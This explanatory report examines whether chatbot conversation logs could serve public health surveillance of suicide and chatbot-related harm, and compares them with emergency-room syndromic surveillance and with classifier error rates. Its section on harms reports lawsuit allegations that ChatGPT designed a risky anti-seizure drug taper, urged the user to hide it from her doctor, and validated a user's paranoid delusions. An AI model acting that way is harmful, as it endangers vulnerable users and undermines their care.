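# Public health surveillance from chatbot conversation logs: what can be shared without exposing users

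## What chatbot logs contain and who wants them

Public health surveillance is the routine collection and analysis of health data, which lets authorities notice problems early and respond. Health departments get most of this data from hospitals, laboratories, death certificates and surveys. Over the past few years, stored conversations with chatbots such as ChatGPT have become another record of people's health, outside that system. People ask chatbots for help with essays and emails, but also tell them about symptoms, medicines, violence at home and plans to kill themselves. The companies that run the chatbots keep these conversations, and hardly anyone else can see them.

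Around half of American adults and 64% of teenagers use chatbots, according to a Pew survey cited in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026). *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and that 63.3% of that group had told no one they did so, though some may well have talked to a friend about the problem itself. Some people have confided only in a chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg died at 29 after telling ChatGPT, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts.

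### What a company stores

The main part of a log is the full transcript of the user's messages and the chatbot's replies, but logs also contain much other data. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists the account holder's name, contact details, date of birth and payment information, any files, images or recordings the user uploads, and the date and time of each request. Each request also includes an IP address, which identifies an internet connection and which OpenAI uses to determine the device's general location. Users of some services can also choose to share their exact location from their phone's GPS.

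The logged location is only approximate. A mobile network can route a rural customer's traffic through a city several counties away, and a person using a virtual private network appears to be wherever its server is. Accounts don't correspond exactly to people either, since a couple may share one and a teenager may open three.

Logs also contain labels from classifiers, which are programs that assign a category or score to a message or a whole conversation, such as the likelihood that the user is talking about self-harm. Companies run classifiers mostly for their own purposes. OpenAI monitors content for misuse, estimates users' ages, and alerts parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if it detects a serious safety concern. The labels are guesses, and outsiders cannot check them. In Healthcare Brew's *How safe are chatbots for health data?*, Jennifer King, who studies privacy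 at Stanford, describes people who get a self-harm referral while discussing something else, and acknowledges that classifiers probably miss other cases.

ChatGPT also has a "memory", short notes about the user that carry over from one chat to the next. These notes raise a privacy concern because a single note can list someone's age, job and symptom together, even if the user mentioned them weeks apart. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) audits around 180,000 real ChatGPT conversation logs from more than a thousand users in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria, and compares the privacy risk of the notes with that of the raw chats.

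How long a conversation is kept depends on the user, the company and sometimes a court. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, both remove a chat from their systems within 30 days after the user deletes it, with exceptions for legal and safety reasons. A count made months later will therefore miss many deleted chats, and people may be quickest to delete the ones that matter most for public health surveillance. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets out a longer period for conversations that its automated systems flag as violating its usage policy: up to two years for the text and up to seven for the classifier scores. Once the text is deleted, someone could still count those conversations but could no longer read them. A person who confides a wish to die may not have violated the policy, so the longer period may not apply. Courts can override these schedules. Until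 26 September 2025, a legal order required OpenAI to keep consumer ChatGPT conversations indefinitely, according to the company's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025).

### Distress signals and chatbot-related harm

Chatbot logs include the conversations that matter most to a health department. An incident log is a company's record of conversations flagged for either of two different kinds of event: a crisis, or a chatbot reply that may have caused harm.

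A distress signal is evidence in a chat that the user is unwell or in danger, regardless of how the chatbot responds. For example, if a user writes that they have chosen a date to end their life, that is a distress signal even if the chatbot responds well, by giving them a crisis line and encouraging them to call a friend.

Chatbot-related harm is an event in which the chatbot's replies may have made the user's condition worse, and it can begin without any crisis. Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, died in February 2026, aged 31. Her parents are suing OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*) and encouraged her to keep the plan from her doctor (Astro Awani, *OpenAI berdepan saman baharu susulan kematian pengguna ChatGPT*). A classifier that looks for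 suicidal language would be unlikely to flag a conversation about reducing medication.

The same chats often contain both distress signals and chatbot-related harms. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in Connecticut in August 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported her estate's allegation that ChatGPT had validated his paranoid delusions about her. If the estate is right, the delusions were a distress signal and the replies that fed them were a chatbot-related harm. Other cases are harder to classify. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to point users to help. It is unclear whether these omissions made anyone worse, so whoever keeps the incident log has to decide beforehand whether to count them as harms.

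Distress signals and chatbot-related harm fit two separate traditions in public health. Distress signals resemble the data used in disease surveillance, where officials want to know how many cases occurred in a place this week and whether that is more than usual. One case makes little difference, and officials can look for the cause after they see a rise. Chatbot-related harm is closer to a report of a drug's side effects. A single well-documented case can be enough to raise a suspicion, and reviewers want to know the dose, the timing, what else the patient was taking, and whether the symptoms stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug. The chatbot equivalents would be the model version, what the user had said earlier, the exact reply, and what the user did next. Logs usually don't show what the user did next because they end when the user stops typing.

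Chatbots were released without a reporting system of this kind. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight*, the US Food and Drug Administration had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care as of November 2026. The reporting duties that come with authorisation therefore do not clearly apply to them.

Research on delusions illustrates what the details of conversations can reveal. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes two preprints by Jared Moore, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, and others, who analysed nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people. They found that user and chatbot both contributed to the break with reality: the person could start a delusion, which the chatbot then sustained over time. Nobody could have learned this from a count of flagged chats, but 19 people are too few to estimate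 how often it happens.

### Four forms in which the data could leave

Suppose a school bus driver in a rural county tells a chatbot at two in the morning that she has decided to kill herself after her daughter's birthday. The company running the chatbot could release information about her conversation in any of four forms.

| Form of release | What the recipient would get |
|---|---|
| De-identified transcript | The whole conversation, with placeholders for her name, her daughter's name and the town. Her job, the hour and the birthday may still be there. |
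| One labelled row per conversation | A line in a spreadsheet: the week, the county, an age band, "explicit suicidal planning: yes", "crisis line offered: no", the model version. None of her own words. |
| Written summary of a group | A paragraph about several hundred similar conversations, noting for instance that many users wrote after night shifts and that the chatbot offered a crisis line once and then dropped the subject. |
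| Table of counts | A number for her county in that week, which includes her. |

De-identification, in the first row, means removing or replacing names and other details that point to a person. It keeps more of the log than any other form. In the lawsuit that newspaper companies brought over the training of ChatGPT, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified user logs, and in December 2025 she refused to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). She held that OpenAI had not shown how its users' privacy was at risk, given the de-identification and a protective order.

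Labelled rows omit the wording of conversations, but an analyst can still use them to investigate questions that no one had thought of when the company made the file, such as whether failures to offer a crisis line cluster in one version of the model. The analyst can't use them to find a problem the company had no label for. A summary can include unexpected problems, but readers must trust the person or software that wrote it. Counts are useful only for questions someone has already asked. Companies share counts most readily. OpenAI, for example, has published its own estimates of how many users are in crisis, but only for its users as a whole, not for individual counties.

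### Who asks, and who has the logs now

Health authorities have begun to treat chatbot use as part of their work. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) describes a World Health Organization workshop held in January 2026 with more than 30 specialists. They recommended recognising the use of generative AI, including general-purpose assistants as well as mental health apps, as a public mental health concern, and tracking long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence. Starting in July 2027, a California law will require companion chatbot companies to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

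Researchers want the logs because they have little other data. Greene-Sanders (2026), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, told Congress that much of what is known about people's interactions with chatbots comes from short-term studies or company disclosures. In October 2026, a new academic and campaigning alliance, the AI Psychological Research Coalition, listed mental illness, crisis states and deaths among the areas where research is urgent. SmarterArticles reports that the coalition's members also agreed to build shared research infrastructure and coordinate with industry. Regulators can compel companies to answer. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbots and teens’ mental health*, a guide for parents, covers the orders for information that the US Federal Trade Commission sent to chatbot companies.

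Families mostly want one transcript, to learn what a chatbot said to their child or brother. Some have pooled what they have. Etienne Brisson founded the Human Line Project in Canada after his uncle became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient, and by June 2026 it had gathered almost 450 accounts of delusional spirals from 31 countries. Mills Rodrigo calls it the largest repository of such chat logs outside the companies, and Moore's group drew on it. People choose to submit their stories, so the archive contains many bad outcomes but can't be used to estimate how common they are. It also covers only a tiny fraction of the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT each week.

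The companies, and those they give access to, hold nearly everything else. Under its privacy policy, OpenAI discloses personal data to vendors, including providers of "support and safety services". Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users have filed a proposed class action alleging that people at third-party companies read millions of conversations without the users' consent. The policy also permits OpenAI to share aggregated or de-identified data with third parties, and to give personal data to government authorities to protect the safety of users or the public. This leaves OpenAI room to help a health department, but the policy gives the department no right to that help.

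The logs can also be sold. Character.AI, a service on which users talk with invented personalities, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. State attorneys general claim that it holds the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The Justice Department's bankruptcy office asked for a privacy ombudsman to advise the court on which data the company may sell. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the office's filing quoted the chatbot's own assurance to users that it would share nothing without their permission. A firm named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million. Under the terms announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful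 Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), adult users' chat histories will pass to the new owner with the app if the court approves the sale after a hearing set for 7 and 8 December, but under-18 accounts and their data are excluded.

### An invented request

It helps to have one concrete request to test against the methods and objections that follow. Imagine that the health department of an American state writes to a large chatbot company and asks for:

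- (a) weekly counts, for each county, of users whose chats show explicit suicidal planning;
- (b) enough detail about harmful chatbot replies to learn what went wrong.

Request (a) needs only counts, which the company's software can produce without anyone at the department reading users' messages. Request (b) seems to need text, because a reviewer who knows only that there were twelve harmful replies can't tell whether the chatbot got a dose wrong, agreed with a delusion or talked someone out of seeing a doctor. Bowen Wan's parents based their account of what happened to her on more than 270,000 logged messages.

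## How health departments turn emergency-room text into warnings

Request (a), for weekly county counts of people planning suicide, resembles what health departments already do with emergency visits. In syndromic surveillance, analysts look for unusual rises in early signs of illness, such as the reasons people give for going to an emergency department, before anyone has confirmed a diagnosis. In *Data Sharing in a Decentralized Public Health System*, Rigby, Ferdinand and colleagues (2024) trace American investment in syndromic surveillance to the September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed. Departments now use the same systems for heatwaves, overdoses, injuries and suicide.

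The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the National Syndromic Surveillance Program (NSSP). As of 2026, the program receives data from every state and from at least 86% of the nation's emergency departments, according to CDC. More than 7,500 health care facilities contribute data, according to CDC's *About NSSP*. In February 2026, 1,300 people registered for the program's symposium, almost three times as many as in 2020, according to CDC's *Advancing Syndromic Surveillance Through Connection* (2026).

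### One visit, from the front desk to the count

Suppose the school bus driver, instead of telling a chatbot about her plan at two in the morning, drives to the nearest hospital. The nurse at the desk types "SI WITH PLAN", where SI is hospital shorthand for suicidal ideation, meaning thoughts or plans of suicide. This line of free text is the chief complaint. It is supposed to give the patient's own words, but often doesn't, and someone else has to supply it if the patient arrives unconscious, according to CSTE's *Guidance on Understanding Injury and Violence Topics in Syndromic Surveillance* (2026). (CSTE, the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists, is the professional association of epidemiologists in American health departments.)

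The hospital's computers send the visit record to the state or local health department, sometimes through a regional data exchange, so clinicians don't have to fill in a separate report. In Virginia, the record includes the place and time of the visit, demographics such as sex and race, the patient's home zip code, the chief complaint and the diagnosis, according to the Virginia Department of Health's *Limitations of Syndromic Surveillance Data*. The department then sends the record to BioSense, a shared platform that CDC maintains. Most records arrive within 24 hours of the visit, according to CDC's *NSSP and Health Care Providers*. CDC describes them as de-identified, though in a small community the zip code, hour of the visit and complaint could still identify someone.

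Analysts search the records with a program called ESSENCE. It cleans up abbreviations and some misspellings, then sorts visits into syndromes, which are groups of related complaints (Burkom, Loschen and colleagues, *Electronic Surveillance System for the Early Notification of Community-Based Epidemics (ESSENCE)*). A visit for nausea or vomiting, for example, goes into the gastrointestinal group. For a narrower topic, epidemiologists write a search query that serves as their own case definition, the rule that decides which records count as cases.

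The query for suicidal thoughts, which the programme's users published as the NSSP Community of Practice's *CDC Suicidal Ideation v1* (2019), has two routes. A visit counts if its diagnosis field contains one of a list of codes for suicidal thoughts or plans. It also counts if the chief complaint contains a term such as "SUICIDE", "SI" or the misspelling "SUISID", unless the complaint also contains a term from a list of exclusions. Applied literally to the text alone, the query would sort some invented complaints like this:

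| Chief complaint | Counted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SI WITH PLAN | Yes | "SI" is an included term |
| DENIES SI | No | The exclusions cover denials |
| PACEMAKER END OF BATTERY LIFE | No | "END" and "LIFE" together would count, but "END OF BATTERY LIFE" is an exclusion |
| SUICIDAL AND HOMICIDAL | No | "HOMICI" is an exclusion |
| RIGHT SI JOINT PAIN | No | "RIGHT SI" is an exclusion |
| LEFT SI JOINT PAIN | Yes | "SI" is included and nobody excluded "LEFT SI" |

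The last two patients have a sore sacroiliac joint, at the base of the spine. The exclusions don't apply to the diagnosis codes, so the fourth patient would enter the count if a clinician coded the suicidal thoughts. But codes tend to arrive later than the complaint, so the first day's count is provisional.

Suicide attempts are harder to define because a record of an injury often doesn't show what the person intended. CDC's first query for attempts also caught people who had hurt themselves without wanting to die. Its replacement has two tiers (CDC, 2022). The first accepts any visit with a diagnosis code for a suicide attempt, or with codes for both self-harm and suicidal thoughts. The second looks for the same evidence in the chief complaint, or in the complaint and codes combined, and drops visits whose text includes a denial of an attempt or a mention of a past one. When a Colorado health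 department tested a draft on visits from the first half of 2020, 66% of the flagged visits were true cases (the positive predictive value). Many of the false positives were non-suicidal self-harm, and the final version excludes more of those.

Five states took the opposite approach and built a query for all self-harm, whatever the intent. The NSSP Community of Practice's *Self Harm v1* (2026) reports that an early version flagged people who had cut a finger while cooking or woodworking, because it accepted "try" or "attempt" together with "cut". Without that combination, the query's positive predictive value was 88% in Washington, 92% in Kansas and 97% in Vermont. These figures slightly overstate the query's accuracy, because testers accepted a self-harm code as confirmation even if nothing in the narrative supported it. A visit that the query found by its code was therefore almost certain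 to be counted as correct. The figures also leave out the people the query missed.

### The C2 rule

The bus driver's visit is now part of a daily count, and the software checks whether that count is unusual. One widely used rule, C2, compares it with counts from recent days. *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance* (Tokars, Burkom and colleagues, 2009) explains the rule and tests ways to improve it.

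Take Wednesday 18 November. C2 skips the two days before it and uses the seven days before those, 9 to 15 November, as a baseline. Suppose the counts on those days were 9, 12, 10, 7, 13, 9 and 10. Their mean is 10, and their standard deviation, which measures how much they vary, is 2. The software then calculates:

(today's count − baseline mean) ÷ baseline standard deviation

It raises an alert if the result is greater than 3. The threshold here is 10 + (3 × 2) = 16, so the lowest count that raises an alert is 17, which gives 3.5.

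The two-day gap keeps the start of an outbreak out of the baseline. Suppose there were 14 visits on Monday and 15 on Tuesday. Without the gap, the baseline would run from 11 to 17 November, with a mean of about 11.1 and a standard deviation of about 2.9. It would then take 20 visits on Wednesday to trigger an alert, so a real rise to 17 would be missed.

C2 needs only nine days of history and simple arithmetic, which suits a small health department. But its seven-day baseline is too short to give a stable standard deviation, so the threshold can change sharply from week to week. Clinics that close at weekends tend to produce alerts on Mondays. The rule also handles rare events badly. If a rural county had no cases in the baseline week, the mean and standard deviation are both zero, and the formula divides by zero. Programmers can prevent this by setting a minimum standard deviation, but with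 a minimum of 0.2, a single case is five standard deviations above the mean and sets off an alert. With a minimum of 1, it would take four cases.

Tokars and colleagues added artificial visits to real records from 340 hospital emergency departments and measured how often different versions of the rule detected them, with alerts held to 1% of the daily counts tested. The original version detected them 40% of the time. A version with a 28-day baseline, a minimum standard deviation of 1 and an adjustment for the hospital's total visits detected them 65% of the time. ESSENCE also offers more complex rules, including one that CDC describes as switching between two methods depending on how well a regression fits the baseline.

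Burkom and colleagues note that successful users don't base a public health response on an alert alone. An analyst would normally read the chief complaints behind the count and look first for an ordinary explanation, such as a hospital changing how it enters data or a festival bringing thousands of visitors to town. If no such explanation fits, the analyst can compare the rise with other sources. For important topics, CSTE suggests arranging with a local hospital to check the surveillance data against its medical charts. It also advises departments to respond conservatively to alerts about injury and violence, especially when nobody could act on them, because staff tire of alerts when they get too many.

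### Who may see the driver's record

Health departments collect the data under state governments' general power to protect public health. Rigby and colleagues found that few states require hospitals to take part in syndromic surveillance, but many hospitals do so voluntarily. A 2009 federal law encouraged participation by paying hospitals to adopt electronic records and report from them. In West Virginia, however, facilities that fail to report may face administrative or criminal penalties, according to the West Virginia Bureau for Public Health's *Syndromic Surveillance Program*.

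HIPAA, the main federal law on the privacy of health records, allows this reporting but does not itself require it. According to HHS, the federal health department, "covered entities" such as hospitals, doctors' practices and insurers may disclose identifiable health information without the patient's authorisation to a public health authority that the law authorises to receive it for preventing or controlling disease, injury or disability. They generally have to limit what they send to the minimum necessary for the purpose, though they may reasonably rely on the health authority's judgement of what that is. CDC's *National Syndromic Surveillance Program (NSSP)* (2022) classes the programme as public health surveillance, not research, so it doesn't go through the agency's review of research on human subjects.

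A company that offers a chatbot to the general public is ordinarily not a covered entity under HIPAA, so HIPAA doesn't stop it from giving conversations to a health department. But the company also can't rely on HIPAA's public health provision for permission. Its own privacy policy and other laws determine what it may share. A government agency can likewise divide itself into parts that HIPAA covers and parts that it doesn't. Other federal, state or local laws then govern what the uncovered parts share, according to CSTE's reference document on releasing data (2026).

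Analysts at the state or local health department can open the bus driver's individual record, but most federal officials cannot. Some federal staff can see everything, but only to keep the system running. Data-use agreements set out who may use the data and for what. By default, the agreements that Rigby and colleagues describe give CDC only totals for large regions for public health purposes, though states can choose to share more. If visits rose in the region made up of Alaska, Idaho, Oregon and Washington, CDC could not tell from the totals whether one state or all four were affected.

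These limits held until early 2020, when the White House's COVID-19 task force obtained all of the programme's COVID-19 data, apparently by using emergency powers. Some state and local epidemiologists felt that their agreements had been "thrown out the window". Rigby and colleagues argue that the limits had hampered the federal response and that CDC should have more access, with safeguards. An agreement with a chatbot company could face the same problems. If the data are too coarse to use, officials will press for an exception, and a contract may not stop a government that believes it has an urgent reason to override it.

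Before publishing, departments withhold figures based on fewer than a set number of people, a practice called small-count suppression. The threshold varies, and CSTE gives fewer than five and fewer than six as examples. Under its *DOH Small Numbers Publishing Guidelines* (2017), the Washington State Department of Health withholds any count from one to nine, along with any other figure that would let a reader work out the hidden one by subtraction. The North Carolina Division of Public Health also considers population size. It withholds a county's count of one to four injuries if the period is shorter than a year and the county had fewer than 500 emergency visits in total.

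Under Washington's rule, a weekly table of suicidal planning by county would probably be blank for most rural counties. But the rule applies only to publication, and the state exempts sharing between agencies for public health purposes. The department making request (a) could ask for the small numbers under a data-use agreement and publish only the larger ones. The privacy of people in small counties would then depend on the agreement.

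### How chatbot logs compare

Emergency records are flawed, but analysts know roughly which population they describe. A health department knows how many people live in a county, which hospitals report and how many visits they had. It doesn't know how many residents use a particular chatbot unless the company discloses it. If the count of suicidal chats in a county falls by a fifth, fewer residents may be suicidal, or a fifth of the chatbot's users may have switched to a competitor. The company could partly fix this by reporting the number of active users in each county with each count, which would allow the same kind of adjustment that improved C2. But chatbot users would still differ from non-users, and no single company could show how many of its users had left for another.

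The hospital record also contains a home zip code, while the chatbot company usually has only an approximate location, so some of the driver's neighbours could end up in a city's count. That would more easily hide a cluster in a small county than create a false one in the city.

A chatbot company can replace the classifier that flags suicidal planning for every user overnight, whereas hospitals rarely all change their software or coding habits on the same day. If the new classifier flagged more chats, the C2 rule would raise false alerts across the country. If it flagged fewer, the rule could miss a real rise. An update to the chatbot itself is harder to correct for, because people may confide more in a version that seems warmer. A health department would need to know the date of every such change. The company could also run the old and new classifiers side by side for a few weeks to help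 analysts see how much of a jump came from the new classifier.

Many hospitals take part by choice, so the duty to report is less of a difference between them and a chatbot company than it may seem. But hospitals have clear legal permission to share the data, some have received federal money to do so, and they know the health department's staff. The company receiving request (a) has none of these. It could refuse, or it could agree and later stop, in which case the department would lose its baseline.

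Checking is the hardest part to reproduce with chatbot logs. A line reading "SI WITH PLAN" refers to a patient whom a clinician examined, and the chart records the result, but a flagged chat comes with only its transcript. A reviewer inside the company could judge from the transcript whether the classifier had interpreted the words correctly, which would give a kind of positive predictive value. Nobody could tell whether the user was drunk, writing a novel or in real danger. The department couldn't do even the first check itself without seeing the text, which request (a) was meant to avoid.

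With weekly counts, a C2 baseline and its gap would stretch back nine weeks instead of nine days, and no alert could go out until the week ended. If the department wants early warning, it should ask for daily counts, but those would be smaller and less stable, and would reveal more about users.

### Google Flu Trends

In November 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which used web searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms. Ginsberg and colleagues compared 50 million common searches with CDC's past figures and kept the 45 that matched best (*Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, 2009). The estimates were available in about a day, compared with one to two weeks for CDC's reports from doctors, and the two agreed closely in testing.

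Within months, the original model badly underestimated the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which arrived in spring, outside the usual flu season. Google rebuilt the model, but *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that the new version's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. During the 2012–13 season, its estimate of the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double CDC's. Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

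Lazer and colleagues gave two main explanations. First, Google had 50 million searches to choose from and little flu data to match them against, so some searches were bound to fit by chance, or because they were popular every winter. Second, Google kept changing its search engine. When it began suggesting related searches and possible diagnoses, people may have searched for flu terms more often without being any sicker. Outsiders could only guess at the details because Google never published the 45 searches.

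The most damaging result for Flu Trends was that a simple forecast from CDC's own delayed figures was more accurate, with an average error of 0.31 percentage points against 0.49. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23, so the searches were useful as a supplement to doctors' reports, but not as a replacement.

Chatbot logs have some advantages over searches. A person who writes "I have chosen a date" reveals much more than one who searches for "flu symptoms", and the department would be counting statements, not picking words that happened to match past data. But the logs, like searches, depend on a product that its owner keeps changing. They also lack a benchmark as good as the one that revealed Flu Trends' errors. The obvious candidate is the emergency count of suicidal thoughts, and a department could test whether chat counts rise before it does. If the two disagreed, though, it would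 be hard to know which was wrong, because the emergency count misses people who confide only in a chatbot, and they are the main reason to want the logs.

### What SimSimi's users said about COVID-19

Researchers have begun looking for public health trends in chatbot messages, but so far they have mostly studied what people talk about, not how many are ill. An early study by Schubel and colleagues compared how often different age, sex and racial groups used a COVID-19 chatbot's symptom checker and its lessons. Chin, Lima and colleagues analysed the messages themselves in *User-Chatbot Conversations During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. They worked with the company behind SimSimi, a small-talk chatbot that has run since 2002, and searched its English-language conversations from 2020 and 2021 for words such as "covid", "lockdown", "mask" and "fever".

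The search produced 19,782 messages from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Malaysia and the Philippines, which the researchers grouped into 6,594 blocks of three. Software sorted the blocks into 18 topics. Questions to the chatbot about COVID-19 made up 30.6% of the blocks, preventive behaviour 25.3%, and the physical and psychological impact of the disease 16%. Users were more negative when they discussed masks, lockdowns and case counts than when they made small talk.

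A health department could use the SimSimi data to learn which questions people were asking, or that lockdowns were making them miserable, but not to find an outbreak. SimSimi kept no names, ages or addresses, and inferred each user's country from their device's time zone when they installed the app. The researchers also masked long numbers and chose not to quote whole blocks. Together, these measures protected users fairly well, but without more detailed locations it was impossible to count users by county. The researchers also removed sexual and abusive messages, and they acknowledge that this may have removed some of the anger.

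The number of blocks can fall while infections rise. The researchers collected 5,292 blocks from 2020 and only 1,302 from 2021, although all five countries recorded more infections in the second year. People may have grown tired of the subject, or fewer of them may have been using SimSimi, but we can't tell which without the number of users in each year.

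## What is counted as a case, and what the law makes companies report

A chatbot company can easily look up how many people used its product in a week, which is the figure missing from the SimSimi data. Working out how many of them were planning suicide is much harder, because nobody can read hundreds of millions of people's chats. The company has to rely on a classifier, which will miss some people and wrongly flag others.

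Suppose 100 people use a chatbot and 10 of them are planning suicide. The classifier flags 8 of those 10, and also 9 of the other 90. Epidemiologists would describe its performance with these measures:

- sensitivity, the share of true cases that it flags: 8 of 10, or 80%
- specificity, the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone: 81 of 90, or 90%
- positive predictive value, the share of flags that are true cases: 8 of 17, or 47%

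The positive predictive value depends on both the classifier and how common the cases are. If only 1 user in 100 were planning suicide, the same classifier would wrongly flag about 10 of the other 99, and fewer than one flag in ten would be correct.

### OpenAI's estimates

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which the company published on 27 October 2025. It estimated how many users and messages showed signs of three problems:

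| Problem | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.15%, with explicit indicators of potential planning or intent | 0.05%, with explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07%, with possible signs of an emergency | 0.01% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15%, with potentially heightened attachment | 0.03% |

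ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, according to the IET's *OpenAI reveals data on ChatGPT users showing signs of crisis*. The percentages correspond to about 1.2 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning or intent and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. Some people belong to more than one group, so adding the rows together would count them more than once. Multiplying the weekly figures by 52 wouldn't give a yearly total either, because many of the same people may be in crisis week after week.

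The two suicide figures also use different case definitions. The figure for users includes only explicit indicators, such as a chosen date, while the figure for messages also includes implicit ones, such as "they'd be better off without me". Someone who only hints would add to the figure for messages but not the figure for users.

OpenAI called the figures an initial analysis and warned that they might change materially as its definitions, methods and users changed, and that later measurements might not be directly comparable. A health department that saw 0.15% one year and 0.20% the next could not conclude that more users were suicidal.

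OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases, and compared the problem to testing for a rare disease. But it didn't give the system's sensitivity or specificity, or explain whether it had corrected the percentages for errors. Errors matter a great deal when the percentages are this small. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 user in every 667 would produce a figure of 0.15% even if no users were suicidal. OpenAI's estimate is probably much better than that, but outsiders can't check.

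OpenAI released even less about harmful replies, the subject of request (b). It estimated that an update to GPT-5 had led to 65% fewer replies that fell short of its standards in conversations about suicide, and about 80% fewer in those about emotional reliance. Without the starting rates, nobody can convert these relative reductions into a number of bad replies. OpenAI also published absolute scores from a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, in which the new model met the standards 91% of the time, up from 77% for its predecessor. But the company had picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower.

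Any count of harmful replies would also depend on who judged them, and two careful reviewers could get quite different totals from the same incident log. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists whether particular replies were desirable, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

Anthropic has since published an analysis of 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, which found that roughly 6% involved personal guidance, according to *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*. That figure can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.15% because personal guidance is a much broader category, which would include someone wondering whether to change jobs.

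### A classifier with published error rates

Outside the companies, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, built a classifier and reported how often it was wrong. They used a language model to label 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat-4.8M, a public collection of chatbot transcripts. The model scored each conversation from 0 to 2 on how central mental health was, how much the user was seeking help, how much clinical language appeared, and how severe the distress was.

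To check the labels, two people independently judged whether 370 of the conversations were related to mental health. A third person settled the 22 they disagreed about. They agreed on 94%, but most of the conversations were easy to agree on because they obviously had nothing to do with mental health. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.65, where 1 would be perfect.

Against the human labels, the classifier had a sensitivity of 87%, a specificity of 95% and a positive predictive value of 67%. These percentages would fit a sample with about 39 mental health conversations, of which the classifier found 34, and 331 others, of which it wrongly flagged 17. Only about one conversation in ten was a true case, so about a third of the flags were false despite the 95% specificity.

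With the same transcripts and classifier, the broad case definition produced an estimate 23 times as high as the narrow one. The narrow definition required a real person asking for help with a psychological problem, and 0.21% of the conversations met it. The broad definition covered any conversation in which mental health came up, which would include a student's essay on depression, and 4.90% met it.

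### One million users

McBain and colleagues were looking for talk about mental health, not suicidal intent, and they counted conversations, not users. Their error rates still make a useful illustration. Imagine that a classifier with the same sensitivity and specificity looks for suicidal planning among one million weekly users, and that OpenAI's 0.15% is the true rate:

- 1,500 users are planning suicide, and the classifier flags 87% of them, or 1,305.
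- 998,500 users are not, and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of them, or 49,925.
- Of the 51,230 flagged users, 1,305 are true cases. The positive predictive value is about 2.5%.

The classifier is no worse than it was in the validation sample, where 67% of its flags were right. True cases are simply about 70 times rarer, so the false flags swamp them. Raising the sensitivity would hardly help, since even a classifier that caught all 1,500 would still be wrong about 97% of the people it flagged. The specificity matters far more:

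| Specificity | False flags per million users | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 49,925 | 2.5% |
| 99% | 9,985 | 12% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 57% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 93% |

A company could plausibly achieve a specificity above 95%. Explicit suicidal planning is easier to define than "related to mental health", and a company can have a stronger model re-read everything a simpler classifier flags. *Companion chatbots* (2026), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes OpenAI's description of its methods, which combine classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists, user reports and human review. But a specificity of 99.9% is hard to demonstrate. Even if a tester found no false flags among 3,000 ordinary users, a false-flag rate of 0.1% would still be just possible.

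### Correcting the count

A health department that wants a total, and doesn't need to know which flags are right, can try to subtract the errors. The share of users that the classifier flags has two parts:

flagged rate = (sensitivity × true rate) + ((1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate))

Rearranging this gives the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

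In the illustration, the classifier flagged 5.123% of users. The correction gives (0.05123 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.87 + 0.95 − 1), which is 0.00123 ÷ 0.82, or 0.15%. This is correct only because the specificity was known exactly.

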